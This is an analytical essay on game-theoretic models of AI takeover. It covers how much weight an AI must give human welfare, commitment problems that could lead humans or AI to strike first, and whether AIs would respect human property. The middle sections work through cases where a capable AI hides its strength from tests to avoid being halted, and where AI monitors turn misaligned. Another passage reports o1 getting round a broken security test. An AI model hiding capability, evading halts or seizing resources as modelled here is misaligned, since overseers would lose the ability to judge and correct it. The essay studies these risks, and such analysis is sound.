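Once an AI is fully independent and humans can't hurt it, they will keep their baseline only if the AI cares about them. In Mohseni's model the AI gives a weight of α to the human payoff and 1 − α to its own goal. Its capability, κ, is the goal output it gets from each unit of resources. Giving humans x_h costs the AI κ × x_h and is worth 0.63 to them, so the AI won't do it unless

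α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × κ × x_h.

Solving for α gives the minimum weight:

α > κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63).

With x_h at 0.25, the minimum is about 0.80 at a capability of 10 and 0.98 at a capability of 100. This minimum applies however the two sides bargain, but an AI with all the bargaining power would need slightly more, 0.87 and 0.99 at the same capabilities, because it stops adding to the human share once it would rather keep the next unit.

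Mohseni warns that these values depend on the units, because human welfare and an AI's goal have no common scale. Using units that made every human payoff 100 times larger would cut the minimum at a capability of 100 from 0.98 to 0.28 without changing what the AI would do. But in any units, an AI that becomes ten times as capable has to weigh human welfare ten times as heavily against its own goal.

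Training might also produce an AI that cares about a measure of human welfare rather than welfare itself. Suppose half of the measure tracks how people are doing and the other half never changes. An AI that gives this measure a weight of 0.98 acts like one that gives human welfare a weight of 0.96, which is below the minimum at a capability of 100. Every AI with substantial resources would also have to keep giving human welfare at least the minimum weight, even if AIs that gave humans less tended to spread faster.

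### Whether an AI could ever have enough

The rise from 0.80 to 0.98 depends on what Mohseni calls the "premise of insatiable goals". Under this premise, as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to what that unit is worth to humans at their baseline. An AI with a goal it could finish doesn't fit this premise, but a paperclip maximizer does, because better factories make more paperclips from each tonne of metal.

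The minimum care needed is very different if the premise fails. That could happen if human technology improves as fast as the AI's, so that people need less and less to match their baseline, or if greater capability doesn't make resources more valuable to the AI.

| AI's capability (κ) | Minimum α under the premise | Minimum α if human productivity grows as fast as κ | Minimum α if resources don't become more valuable to the AI |
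|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. 42% of the combinations required an α of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal rose with its capability, but none did when that value didn't rise. In both cases, trade alone kept humans above their baseline in 37% of combinations. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities, but the claim that AI must care almost perfectly clearly depends on the premise that the value of its goal rises with its capability.

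*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that extra options can't lower the best outcome an agent can expect, provided that getting them uses up nothing and changes nothing else. This is weaker than the usual argument for the premise, which is that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. Acquiring resources takes time and can provoke a response, and some goals gain nothing from them.

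Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another part of their book's online supplement, that a complicated AI would probably have at least one goal it could never finish. People, for example, want only so much oxygen but want other things without limit. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red might keep using more resources to make sure the car was red and to stop anyone from repainting it.

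This is a good argument that an AI would always want more, but Mohseni's premise is a stronger claim. An AI that already had nearly everything it wanted might gain almost nothing from more resources. Using up the Earth to raise its confidence about the car from 99.9999% to 99.99999% would hardly be worth any risk, and a slight concern for people could outweigh the gain. But if the AI had no concern for people and ran no risk, even that tiny gain would be enough reason to take their land.

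### Whether a powerful AI would bother to harm humans

In the discussion under *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett defends the claim that AIs would have less reason to harm humans they no longer needed. Barnett compares humans in that position to hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today, so few people have a reason to act against them. More people would have a reason if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments. Wild animals are a counterexample, since people kill them by clearing forests without meaning to harm them. Barnett replies that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate, organise and make agreements, and might enhance their abilities enough to keep up in an economy run by AIs.

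Hunter-gatherers are no obstacle today partly because farmers and states have already taken most of their land, so the comparison with them is less reassuring than it seems. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI might see even weak humans as a threat, because humans could build a rival superintelligence.

Barnett also argues that even a deal that amounted to extortion wouldn't leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth. Mohseni's model contradicts this. New wealth makes it possible for everyone to gain, but who gains depends on disagreement points and bargaining power. In the example above, AI made resources four times as productive in human hands and still left humans 23% worse off.

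Steven Byrnes, who argued with Barnett in the same discussion, described how such deals could get worse for humans. An AI might offer not to release a pandemic in return for money, and humans would be glad to pay. That AI or another could then demand far more. As war became less dangerous for AIs and humans had less to offer, the terms would keep getting worse, until AIs offered humans a painless death if they didn't resist, which would still be better for both sides than fighting.

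Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's case. If an AI could get what it wanted without taking anything from humans, they would keep what they had even if bargaining failed. But an AI with insatiable goals would want what humans had. Mohseni also agrees that satisfying people who cared only about consumption would take few resources, so an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm them.

But people may also want to keep the power to correct an AI, and correction threatens even a modest goal. Suppose this power accounts for half of what people value, and no amount of wealth would make up for losing all of it. Suppose also that the AI has all the bargaining power and has fully achieved its goal, and that full control would give humans a 50% chance of overriding that goal. In Mohseni's model, humans then stay above their baseline only if α is at least 0.5, however capable the AI is. If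 the chance is 90%, α must be at least 0.64, so an AI has to care more about people to accept more effective oversight.

Another reason for optimism is that growth could make the resources humans need a tiny share of what AIs have. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that had spread through the solar system might hardly notice the loss if it left Earth that light. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that nobody gives up even a small amount without a motive. If AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would lose them one part in 2.2 billion of the energy they could collect. The same fraction of the $170 billion that Yudkowsky gives as the fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault is $77, and Arnault doesn't hand out $77 just because he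 wouldn't miss it. Nor would he pay someone $77 for a biscuit that he could buy for less elsewhere.

In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about an even smaller amount of resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping 8 billion people alive takes about 800 gigawatts. They argue that an AI would provide this energy only if it preferred keeping people alive to everything else it could do with it.

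Mohseni gives the same reply to the argument from growth. An AI that doesn't need, fear or care about humans loses something on every unit of resources humans keep, whether they keep a quarter of the total or a billionth. Growth lowers how much care humans need from an AI, but it doesn't make the AI care. Soares makes this point about horses in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Some horses are still around after they stopped being economically useful because some people like having them.

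### Disagreements about facts and about AI goals

Some of these disagreements are about engineering and economics, such as how soon robots could run the whole supply chain for computing, how much damage humans could still do to a stronger AI, and whether a growing AI economy would compete with people for land and energy. Barnett expects humans to be mostly out of the AIs' way, while Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI would start on Earth, where sparing the planet would slow its expansion. People can study many of these questions before any AI becomes independent.

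People who agree that an AI would need few resources to keep humans alive could still disagree about whether it would do so. Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks AIs that seized power would probably have at least a small motive to do this, either because they cared a little or because someone else would offer them something in return. He still expects about half of all people to die after a takeover, partly because killing many of them might help the AIs win.

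A commenter replied that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a slight share of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that by slight care he meant being willing to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources on humans, which seemed to him a natural way to care.

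How much an AI needs to care about humans depends on the kind of goal it has. Suppose a fully independent AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.9, and s is 4. If its own goal has constant returns, as in Mohseni's basic model, it willingly gives humans 32% of the resources at a capability of 10 and nothing at a capability of 100. If it instead values each doubling of its own share equally, and each doubling of the human share equally, it divides resources in proportion to the weights. Humans then get 90% at any capability. Even a weight of one billionth would get them a billionth of the resources, which Greenblatt estimates would be enough to keep them alive.

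Yudkowsky expects commercial pressure to favour AIs that never settle for enough. He argues that if an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He also describes a security test of OpenAI's 2024 model o1. A fault in the test stopped the software that o1 had to break into from starting, so o1 found a way to start it and read out the answer. This shows persistence at a task, which isn't the same as an unlimited desire for resources. Yudkowsky also argues that a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy, if this were the easiest way to get what it wanted.

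Developers might be able to train AIs to want less. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. In one of their examples, an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of succeeding if it tries to take over the universe, and a 51% chance of being paid what humans promised if it cooperates. It would choose to cooperate for a promised payment of about $394. But an AI that was 99% sure it could take over would accept a payment only if it was even surer that humans would pay. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful AIs might rebel for this reason, and hope that weaker ones could first help make later systems safe.

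There is early evidence that training can produce such attitudes. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments and found all of them risk-averse. They could set how risk-averse one model was by training it further. But the models were choosing investments for a portfolio, and adding a clearly worse option could change how strongly they preferred one of the others. The results are therefore weak evidence about what an AI would want for itself if it could take over.

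Some unintended goals might also take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) gives the example of an AI that wants high scores from whatever grades its work. Developers could promise it a high score unless they caught it behaving dangerously, so it would have less to gain from deceiving them. Redwood Research accepts that this wouldn't make AIs safe once they were vastly more powerful than humanity. Satisfying such goals could also backfire if an AI had a more ambitious goal, because the AI would then be free to concentrate on that one.

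## Why promises made before a shift in power may not hold

An AI that humans could still switch off might offer them a generous share of everything it would ever produce. Even if the offer suited both sides, humans might be right to refuse it, because nobody could enforce it once the AI was strong enough to take their share. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, where a party cannot make a believable promise because it will later have the power and the motive to break it.

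Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses this problem to explain why states sometimes fight even though a deal would leave both better off. A state that expects to become weaker may attack while it still can because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. This can happen even when both states correctly judge each other's strength and aims, so being able to read an AI's goals would not by itself solve the problem.

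### A deal that both sides want

Suppose humans and an AI have 100 to divide in each of two rounds, and neither side minds waiting. A fight in the first round destroys 20% of what both rounds would have produced, and the winner gets the rest. Humans would win a fight 90% of the time in the first round but only 10% of the time in the second, because the AI will have improved by then.

Suppose humans and an AI divide 100 in each of two rounds. In either round, one side can start a fight over everything that remains, which destroys a fifth of it and leaves the rest to the winner. Humans have a 90% chance of winning in the first round, but the AI has a 90% chance in the second. Fighting in the first round is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 200, or 144, to humans and 16 to the AI. Both would prefer a deal that gave humans 75 in each round, which would be worth 150 to humans and 50 to the AI. But in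 the second round the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 100, or 72, from fighting, so it would no longer settle for the 25 it had agreed to. Humans can therefore count on at most 28 in that round. Even if the AI let them have all 100 in the first round, waiting would be worth at most 128 to them, so they do better to fight at the start, although this destroys 40.

This is the best case for waiting. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes the demands and leaves the other side only what it could expect from fighting, which here would be 8.

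Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Bargaining fails when power shifts in a single round by more than the gains from peace, with power measured as what a side can secure by force. In the example, the AI's power rises from 16 to 72. That is a shift of 56, and peace saves only 40. For very patient sides that divide an endless stream of output, the condition becomes

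Δ > d / (1 − d),

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the share of output that a fight would destroy.

| Share a fight would destroy (d) | Largest shift in the odds that peace can survive |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 percentage points |
| One third | 50 percentage points |
| 50% | 100 percentage points |

A smaller shift in power can cause a fight when the fight would do less damage. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power between humans and AI. Models improve steadily as developers add data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may increasingly improve themselves.

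### Why humans might halt AI early

Mohseni applies the same reasoning to a milder choice than war. After a first round of bargaining, humans can halt the move to more capable and independent AI, which keeps the first deal in place. They halt whenever they expect the next deal to be worse for them. If they would halt at some level of AI independence or bargaining power, they would also halt at every higher level. Some of these halts are wasteful, because a different division in the second round would have been better for at least one side and worse for neither. If the AI could bind itself to such a division, humans would not halt.

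In an example computed by Mohseni, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, and the share of pre-AI welfare humans would lose if bargaining failed rises from 20% to 80%. Mohseni varies how independent the AI becomes and how much bargaining power it gains. Wasteful halts occur in 65% of the cases if the AI gives human welfare no weight, in 86% if the weight is 0.8, in 43% if it is 0.99, and in none if it is 0.998 or more. A moderately caring AI is halted in more cases than one that gives human welfare no weight because it gives humans a better first deal, which they can keep by halting. As with Mohseni's other computed cases, these percentages are shares of the cases examined, not probabilities.

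The result treats humans as one party, but they may not act as one. Powell models a state whose rulers start a wasteful war because victory would help them stay in power. Similarly, a company or government that owed its position to AI might press on even if humans as a whole would gain from a halt.

History also suggests that fear of decline is seldom the only cause of a war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so the fear probably made them more willing to risk war rather than determined to start one.

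### Why an AI might strike first or hide its strength

An AI that expects humans to act early has reason to act even earlier. In the two-round example, the AI gets 16 if humans attack, but it would get 48 by striking first if surprise raised its chance of winning from 10% to 30%. Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works like a sudden shift in power, because a side that holds back gives the other the chance to strike. The table above applies here too. If a fight would destroy 20% of output, and striking first instead of second improves a side's odds by more than 25 points, at least one side will want to attack however output is divided.

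Fearon compares this problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help them, however long they expect to live, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. Fearon doubts that the pure form of this problem has caused many wars, since states usually live at peace for years with the same weapons before a crisis. That is less reassuring about AI, because its weapons and abilities could change within months.

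Once a fight began, it might also be hard to limit. Goldstein points out that human enemies often spare each other's cities and civilians because each side has its own to protect. AIs might have no cities or civilians, so humans would have little to offer in return for restraint.

The AI could do better by hiding than by striking first. If it reached the second round unnoticed, it could expect a payoff of at least 72 there. Even if humans attacked whenever they caught it hiding, hiding would still beat the payoff of 48 from striking first, unless they caught it more than about 43% of the time.

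Mohseni's second result concerns this choice. Humans test an AI and then decide whether to halt it. A weak AI always looks weak, but a capable one can hide its capability at some loss to itself, and tests catch some of the AIs that do this. Suppose that letting an AI continue is worth 1 to humans if it is weak, 5 if it is capable and aligned, and −20 if it is capable and misaligned. If 40% of AIs are misaligned, letting a capable AI continue is worth −5 on average, so humans would halt any AI they knew to be capable. Suppose also that an AI gains 10 from continuing and loses 1 by hiding, and that tests catch half of those that hide. Hiding is then worth 4 on average to a capable AI, while honesty is worth 0 because humans would halt it.

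Every capable AI therefore hides its capability, whatever its goals. An aligned AI wants to continue as much as a misaligned one does, and if it cares about humans, it also wants to continue because they would benefit from keeping it. Humans who caught an AI hiding would learn that it was capable, but not whether it was aligned. With these numbers, humans keep trusting weak test results as long as no more than about 29% of AIs are capable. If 20% are, hiding reduces humans' expected payoff per AI from 0.8 to 0.3.

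Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt should not depend on capability alone, because that gives every capable AI a reason to hide its capability. The result also depends on hiding having little downside for the AI and being hard to detect. In the example, capable AIs would show their strength if tests caught more than 90% of those that hid it. Training that made an AI strongly averse to deception would have the same effect, because hiding would then have a greater downside for the AI.

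### Rights that only protect AIs from harm

Salib and Goldstein also use the commitment problem to argue against giving AIs legal protection from deletion but no right to trade. Humans already have a reason to withdraw this protection, because they lose whatever the AI gains from it. If they also expect AI to overpower them later, they have reason to attack while they can. An AI that understands this will not trust the protection and has its own reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein call this a "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who traced a war to Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

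They argue that rights to trade avoid the trap because both sides gain from them. Trade raises the gains from peace in Powell's condition. In the two-round example, humans would do as well by waiting as by fighting if trade added 8 to each round and the AI took no more than 72 in the second. But if the AI no longer needed humans by the second round, first-round trade would have to add 16. If the AI also left humans only 8 in the second round, first-round trade would have to add 36. Rights to trade therefore make early conflict less likely but don't remove its cause, and they help least when the AI is about to stop needing humans.

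### Slowing the shift

Goldstein's remedy is to cap how fast AI capabilities grow and to limit the use of AI to improve AI. Suppose the two sides divide 100 a year forever, a fight would destroy 20% of all later output, and humans' chance of winning falls evenly from 90% to 10%. If both sides have a yearly discount factor (δ) of 0.9, peace can last only if the fall takes at least nine years. If δ is 0.97, it must take at least 32. More patient humans need a slower shift because they give more weight to the later years, when their position is weaker.

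A slow shift in power may keep the peace without protecting the weaker side. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which each piece of territory a state gains makes it slightly more likely to win a war. The rising state makes a series of small demands, each just acceptable to the weaker state, so the two never fight but the weaker state keeps giving up territory.

While AIs are weak, governments can enforce a cap on them, provided they can also stop rival developers from breaking it. If the cap later fails, nobody will be able to restore it. Permanent monitoring might also come to seem too expensive. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower wondered whether the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might oblige the United States to start a war at the best moment.

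A rising side can also give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. An AI could hand over chips or accept an off-switch, and humans would not have to trust its word as long as the switch worked. But Goldstein warns that a bargain over an off-switch is itself a bargain over power, which makes compromise difficult. In 1939, Finland refused Stalin's demand for some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. An AI might similarly refuse an off-switch because it expects humans to use it to press for more.

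### Paying in advance

Benefits the AI gives humans before the shift need no enforcement afterwards if it cannot take them back, as with medical knowledge that has already saved lives. But the AI may not have enough to give. In the two-round example, it has only 100 to give in the first round, and humans would need at least 116 to make up for the second. A larger shift requires the AI to give more beforehand, when it is still weak and has the least to give.

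### Commitments built while humans have leverage

Mohseni recommends that, while humans can still halt AI, they build devices that bind it to future terms, since any device built later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. Such a device would have to keep binding the AI even though the AI might by then be able to outthink whoever enforced it. Mohseni argues that the enforcer would have to be either another AI, whose own care for humans would then matter, or a constraint inside the AI, which is a form of alignment.

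Using AIs as enforcers carries a further risk, because the enforcers may be misaligned too. Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 25% of their resources, misaligned ones leave nothing, and AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep. Misaligned AIs then spread unless monitors take more than 25% of their resources on average. Monitors that catch 90% of misaligned AIs and confiscate half their resources take 45%, which is enough. But if the monitors come from the same population, each misaligned AI also means one fewer honest monitor. In Mohseni's model, once about 44% of the population is misaligned, misaligned AIs go on to replace the rest.

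A device could instead bind humans. Fearon observes that a declining state would not need to attack early if it could commit itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. The "dead hand" system described earlier would be such a commitment, and it would enforce itself as long as the AI could not disable it.

### Making deals with AI now

The 2026 proposals by Thornley and MacAskill and by Redwood Research would reward AIs, with payments or high scores, for behaving well while they are still weak. The AI acts first in these deals, so humans must then keep their promise to reward it. This avoids part of the commitment problem, because humans already have the AI's help by the time the balance of power shifts.

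The AI, in turn, has to worry that humans won't pay what they promised. By the time payment is due, it may be an outdated model, weaker than humans and much weaker than its successors. The legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would let it sue for as long as human courts still had authority. Humans would also have a reason to pay, since newer AIs could see how they had treated the older ones. But if a newer AI had taken over, humans might no longer have the means to pay.

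A deal of this kind could also weaken the motive to hide. In the testing example, hiding is worth 4 to a capable AI, so a believable reward worth more than 4 would lead it to reveal its strength. But the AI would have to trust humans to deliver the reward after they had halted it, when it could not force them to. A deal that secures help or honesty from a weak AI also does not secure restraint from a strong one, because the strong AI would have to keep its own promise after the shift.

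## Whether AIs would protect human property to protect their own

An AI strong enough to break its promises to humans might still have to live among other AIs. If it owned property, it would want them to leave that property alone, and some optimists think it would therefore leave human property alone too. Assadi makes this argument at length in *The case for AI property rights*. The argument would apply even if humans were weak and there were no demand for their work. Humans could live on income from land and shares while AIs did all the work.

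### The fear of being next

Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't expropriate Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states have enough votes to strip Alaskans of their rights by amending the constitution, and they would easily win a war. Part of the reason is that other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that expropriation would make everyone else wonder who was next, and they would stop working and investing for gains they might not get to keep.

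Guive Assadi's evidence that seizing property damages an economy is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks seized industry and grain and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. In a February 2026 interview, AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. The world war and the civil war caused some of this collapse. The Bolsheviks also took from people whose work the economy depended on. If humans produced nothing, taking their property would do similar damage only if it made the AIs that did the work fear for their own.

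Hanson made an earlier version of the argument in *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree would care whether the locals respected property, not how they answered surveys about their values. Hanson therefore wanted robots to use the same law among themselves as they used with humans.

His follow-up the next day, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, explains why such a law might last. Short people could kill all the tall people, and workers could kill retirees and share out their savings. Hanson thinks one reason they don't is that this would be hard to organise, so the victims would have to own enough to justify the effort. Another is that each success would make the next one easier to organise, giving those who joined in more reason to fear becoming victims later.

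This reasoning doesn't depend on human instincts. Assadi points out that hunter-gatherers expected skilled hunters to share their kills and sometimes murdered those who refused, so respect for property is hardly an innate human value that AIs would lack. Compassion is harder to rule out. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, an essay sympathetic to Hanson, accepts that most people wouldn't rob a powerless minority even if they safely could. The safety of retirees is therefore poor evidence of what law could do without compassion.

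### When joining a seizure would pay

Suppose an AI owns property worth V, and its share of what AIs could take from humans is g. Let p be the amount by which the seizure would raise its own risk of losing everything. It gains by joining if

g > pV.

If V is 100 and g is 2, joining pays as long as p is below 2%.

The value of g depends on how much humans own. The table is based on the assumption that AIs would divide human property in proportion to what each already owned.

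| Human share of all wealth | Gain to an AI that owns 100 (g) | Added risk needed to deter it (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100% |
| 20% | 25 | 25% |
| 2% | 2 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1% |

AIs' fear that their own property would be taken next therefore protects humans best when humans own a small part of a rich world. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, by earning and investing wages. The fear would deter AIs least at the start, when humans owned nearly everything, so humans would need some other protection until AIs owned most property.

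A seizure could also hurt an AI that was sure of keeping its own property. If the seizure frightened suppliers and customers into working and investing less, and the AI's wealth fell by 3% as a result, the AI would lose more than the 2 it had gained.

But the inequality applies only if the AI's own choice decides whether the seizure happens. Suppose p is 5%. An AI that could prevent the seizure would do so, because joining would gain it 2 and lose it 5 on average. If the others were going ahead anyway, it would lose 5 on average whether or not it joined, so it would join to gain the 2. An AI that expected the plot to fail would stay out to avoid being punished with the plotters.

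General restraint and general looting can therefore both be stable, like trade and attack in the stag hunt. Assadi calls secure property a "focal point", an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains why AIs might find it hard to switch from restraint to looting. Plotters would need most of the power in society on their side, but any AI they approached could report them, and a larger plot would be easier to discover. This protection would be much weaker if three AIs held half of all power than if millions did.

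### Which AIs would have something to fear

Filan asked Assadi why AIs that still did useful work should expect to share the fate of humans who did none. Assadi answered that these AIs would eventually be replaced by better ones and have to live on their savings, as the humans did. Assadi said they would then regret having helped set a precedent for robbing those who no longer do useful work.

AIs would have this reason to protect human property only if the precedent would influence later AIs. An AI that expected its successors to rob it whatever it did would gain nothing by sparing humans. There might also be a final generation of AIs that nobody could improve on. It would have no successors to fear, so the generation before it would expect to be robbed whatever it did. The same reasoning could then apply to each earlier generation, as it does to each earlier round of a repeated game with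 a known last round.

Filan raised the possibility of such a limit. Assadi thought it was far off and suggested that changes in business methods, or even in fashion, could make a perfectly engineered AI obsolete. Not knowing which generation would be the last would also help sustain cooperation, as an uncertain end does in repeated games.

AIs that could never become obsolete might still depend on others that could. Filan imagined top AIs doing 60% of all work and lesser ones doing 40%. Assadi thought that robbing humans might provoke the lesser AIs into a general strike, or at least make them demand higher wages. Filan replied that the top AIs could kill the lesser ones and run more copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answered that the threatened AIs might wreck their own data centres, and that small models might always be the cheapest choice for repetitive work, so the top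 AIs would have to build more of them. But the replacements wouldn't need to own property or want it, and without that they would have no reason to strike over the treatment of humans.

### If one AI could do without the rest

Assadi considers three alternatives that AIs might prefer to existing property law. Property could belong to one dominant AI, to a group with superhuman skill at coordination, or to AIs but not humans.

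Assadi concedes that his argument gives no reason to expect restraint from a single AI that could do everything it needed by itself. He thinks such an AI could emerge from a software explosion, in which AI software improves itself very quickly. To estimate the chance of one, he uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, improvements come faster and faster, and if it is below 1, they slow down. Assadi gives roughly even odds that r has been above 1 for AI in recent years. But he puts the chance of a software explosion at only 5–10%, because the supply of chips would hardly grow during one and AIs would have to generate all their own training data.

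He also expects gradual progress because AI abilities are uneven. When he wrote, in the winter of 2025–26, models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. He inferred that AIs would work alongside people for a long time, acquiring property under human law. Models have since become much better at long computer tasks, so some of his examples are already outdated, but the gap between mental and physical work remains.

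Assadi told Filan that he would put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at about 5–10% even if AIs received property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. Most of this risk comes from a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, quickly outgrowing the rest of the economy. The estimate leaves out smaller losses, such as the property he expects some owners to lose as wars and revolutions continue.

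Even if AIs developed gradually, one might still end up ruling alone. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that several AIs might agree to build a single successor that combined their goals.

### If AIs coordinated much better than people

AIs that could act together as a single agent wouldn't need property law to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would let AIs act this way, because private information and commitment problems can prevent agreements even between fully rational parties. AIs could show one another their code, but neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs that run on them. They could build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement, but one party might secretly build a flaw into it.

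Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident. They think that AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves to make this easier, and that humans could not join agreements that depend on this because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. Evidence from real AI agents is mixed so far. Large groups have sometimes coordinated without permission, but teams have also neglected problems that a single agent would have dealt with.

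Even imperfect coordination among AIs could make humans unsafe, if the AIs convinced one another that a seizure would stop with humans. In the example where g is 2 and V is 100, an agreement that cut the added risk from 5% to 1% would make the seizure worthwhile. The better AIs become at making binding promises to each other, the less they risk by seizing someone else's property.

Assadi replies that sophisticated parties usually respect the property of simpler ones. Amazon has legal structures and software that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, but it doesn't take his ice cream. Assadi told Filan that weaker parties can take part in whatever level of law they understand, as long as both sides started under the same legal system. He adds that even colonial conquerors rarely took everything.

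The law can protect an ice-cream seller's property from a company as powerful as Amazon. But Amazon is much weaker than the government that would punish it, and ordinary people help choose that government. Humans living among AIs would need a protector that is likewise much stronger than the AIs and has some reason to take the humans' side.

### A line between AIs and humans

AIs might need very little coordination to follow a simple rule that AIs can own property and humans can't. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a human's property to a hen's eggs. People who see a man take eggs from his own hen don't conclude that he will steal from his neighbours. AIs could similarly trust each other while taking what they liked from humans.

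People have also protected property for some groups and not others. Critics of Assadi's argument point to American slavery, under which courts protected white people's property for generations while treating enslaved people as property. Slaveholders could take everything from one group without much fear that others would do the same to them.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains why an obvious line makes a seizure more attractive. The line helps each plotter guess whose side the others will take. It also reduces their fear of what comes next, because a clear boundary can be "a good stopping point on a slippery slope".

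Much therefore depends on what AIs would infer from a seizure. They might conclude that humans can't own property, or that nobody who has stopped working can. Only the second rule would endanger an obsolete AI. Suppose an AI sees a 10% chance that the others will adopt the second rule, and thinks that rule would raise its risk of being robbed by 30 percentage points. Then p is 3%, and it doesn't join for a gain of 2. If it sees only a 5% chance, p is 1.5%, and it joins.

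The line between who is protected and who is not sometimes moves. Assadi recalls Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor whose poem begins with the persecution of others and ends with his own. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation. But the racial line in American slavery lasted a very long time, so AIs could find historical grounds for expecting such a line to move or to hold.

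Assadi also asks why AIs and humans would end up on opposite sides. Most differences between groups never lead to war, and AIs might instead form rival coalitions that included humans. He thinks that denying AIs rights would make the division between AIs and humans more prominent and invite something like a slave revolt. Haiti's first ruler ordered the killing of the French who remained there after the revolution.

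In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson similarly recommends making the distinction between "them" and "us" less salient and using the same institutions for both. A wide variety of AIs, and of mixtures of human and machine, would also blur the distinction. These measures would probably help while people and AIs still worked together. They would help less once nearly all AIs worked and few humans did, because the difference would then be obvious regardless of the law.

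Filan pointed out that pigs don't want to be killed, yet people kill them without worrying about the example this sets for future AIs. Assadi replied that animals don't follow a rule against killing either. He added that most people have never considered how stronger AIs might judge them, whereas AIs would always know that stronger AIs were coming. But Filan observed that people who work on AI risk do think about this, and most of them still aren't vegetarian. This is weak evidence, since few of them may expect AIs to care about the precedent, but it suggests that imagining oneself as the next victim isn't always enough to stop someone from harming the weak.

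AIs might also take human property without breaking any law. Hanson acknowledges that newcomers to a democracy could vote to overturn the laws that protect existing residents. AIs with votes could set a land tax so high that owners could afford it only by using their land as productively as AIs would. The tax would apply to everyone, so AIs that expected to stay productive would have little reason to fear it.

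### Who would punish a thief

A few reckless AIs could start a wider seizure of human property even if most preferred restraint. Filan supposed each AI might have a 0.5% chance of taking something from humans. If they acted independently, the chance that at least one would is 39% with 100 AIs and over 99% with 1,000. Once one succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi agreed this was a concern but thought AIs might police one another to protect the whole system.

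To protect human property, AIs that had lost nothing themselves would have to act against the thief. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studies people who keep changing partners, so that a victim may never meet the cheater again. Cooperation can survive because others punish the cheater. If everyone carries a label that is updated after each encounter, such as a reputation or a licence, a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. Dal Bó (2005), in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality*, explains that a community can get outsiders to take part by also punishing anyone who fails to punish.

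Suppose each AI earns 1 a round by trading with other AIs and could gain 2 once by robbing a human. The other AIs never trade again with a robber, or with anyone who trades with one. By the grim-trigger formula, this deters robbery without any action by humans if δ is at least 2/3. Trading with an outcast would gain an AI 1 now but lose it 1 in every later round, so AIs refuse to do it if δ is at least 1/2.

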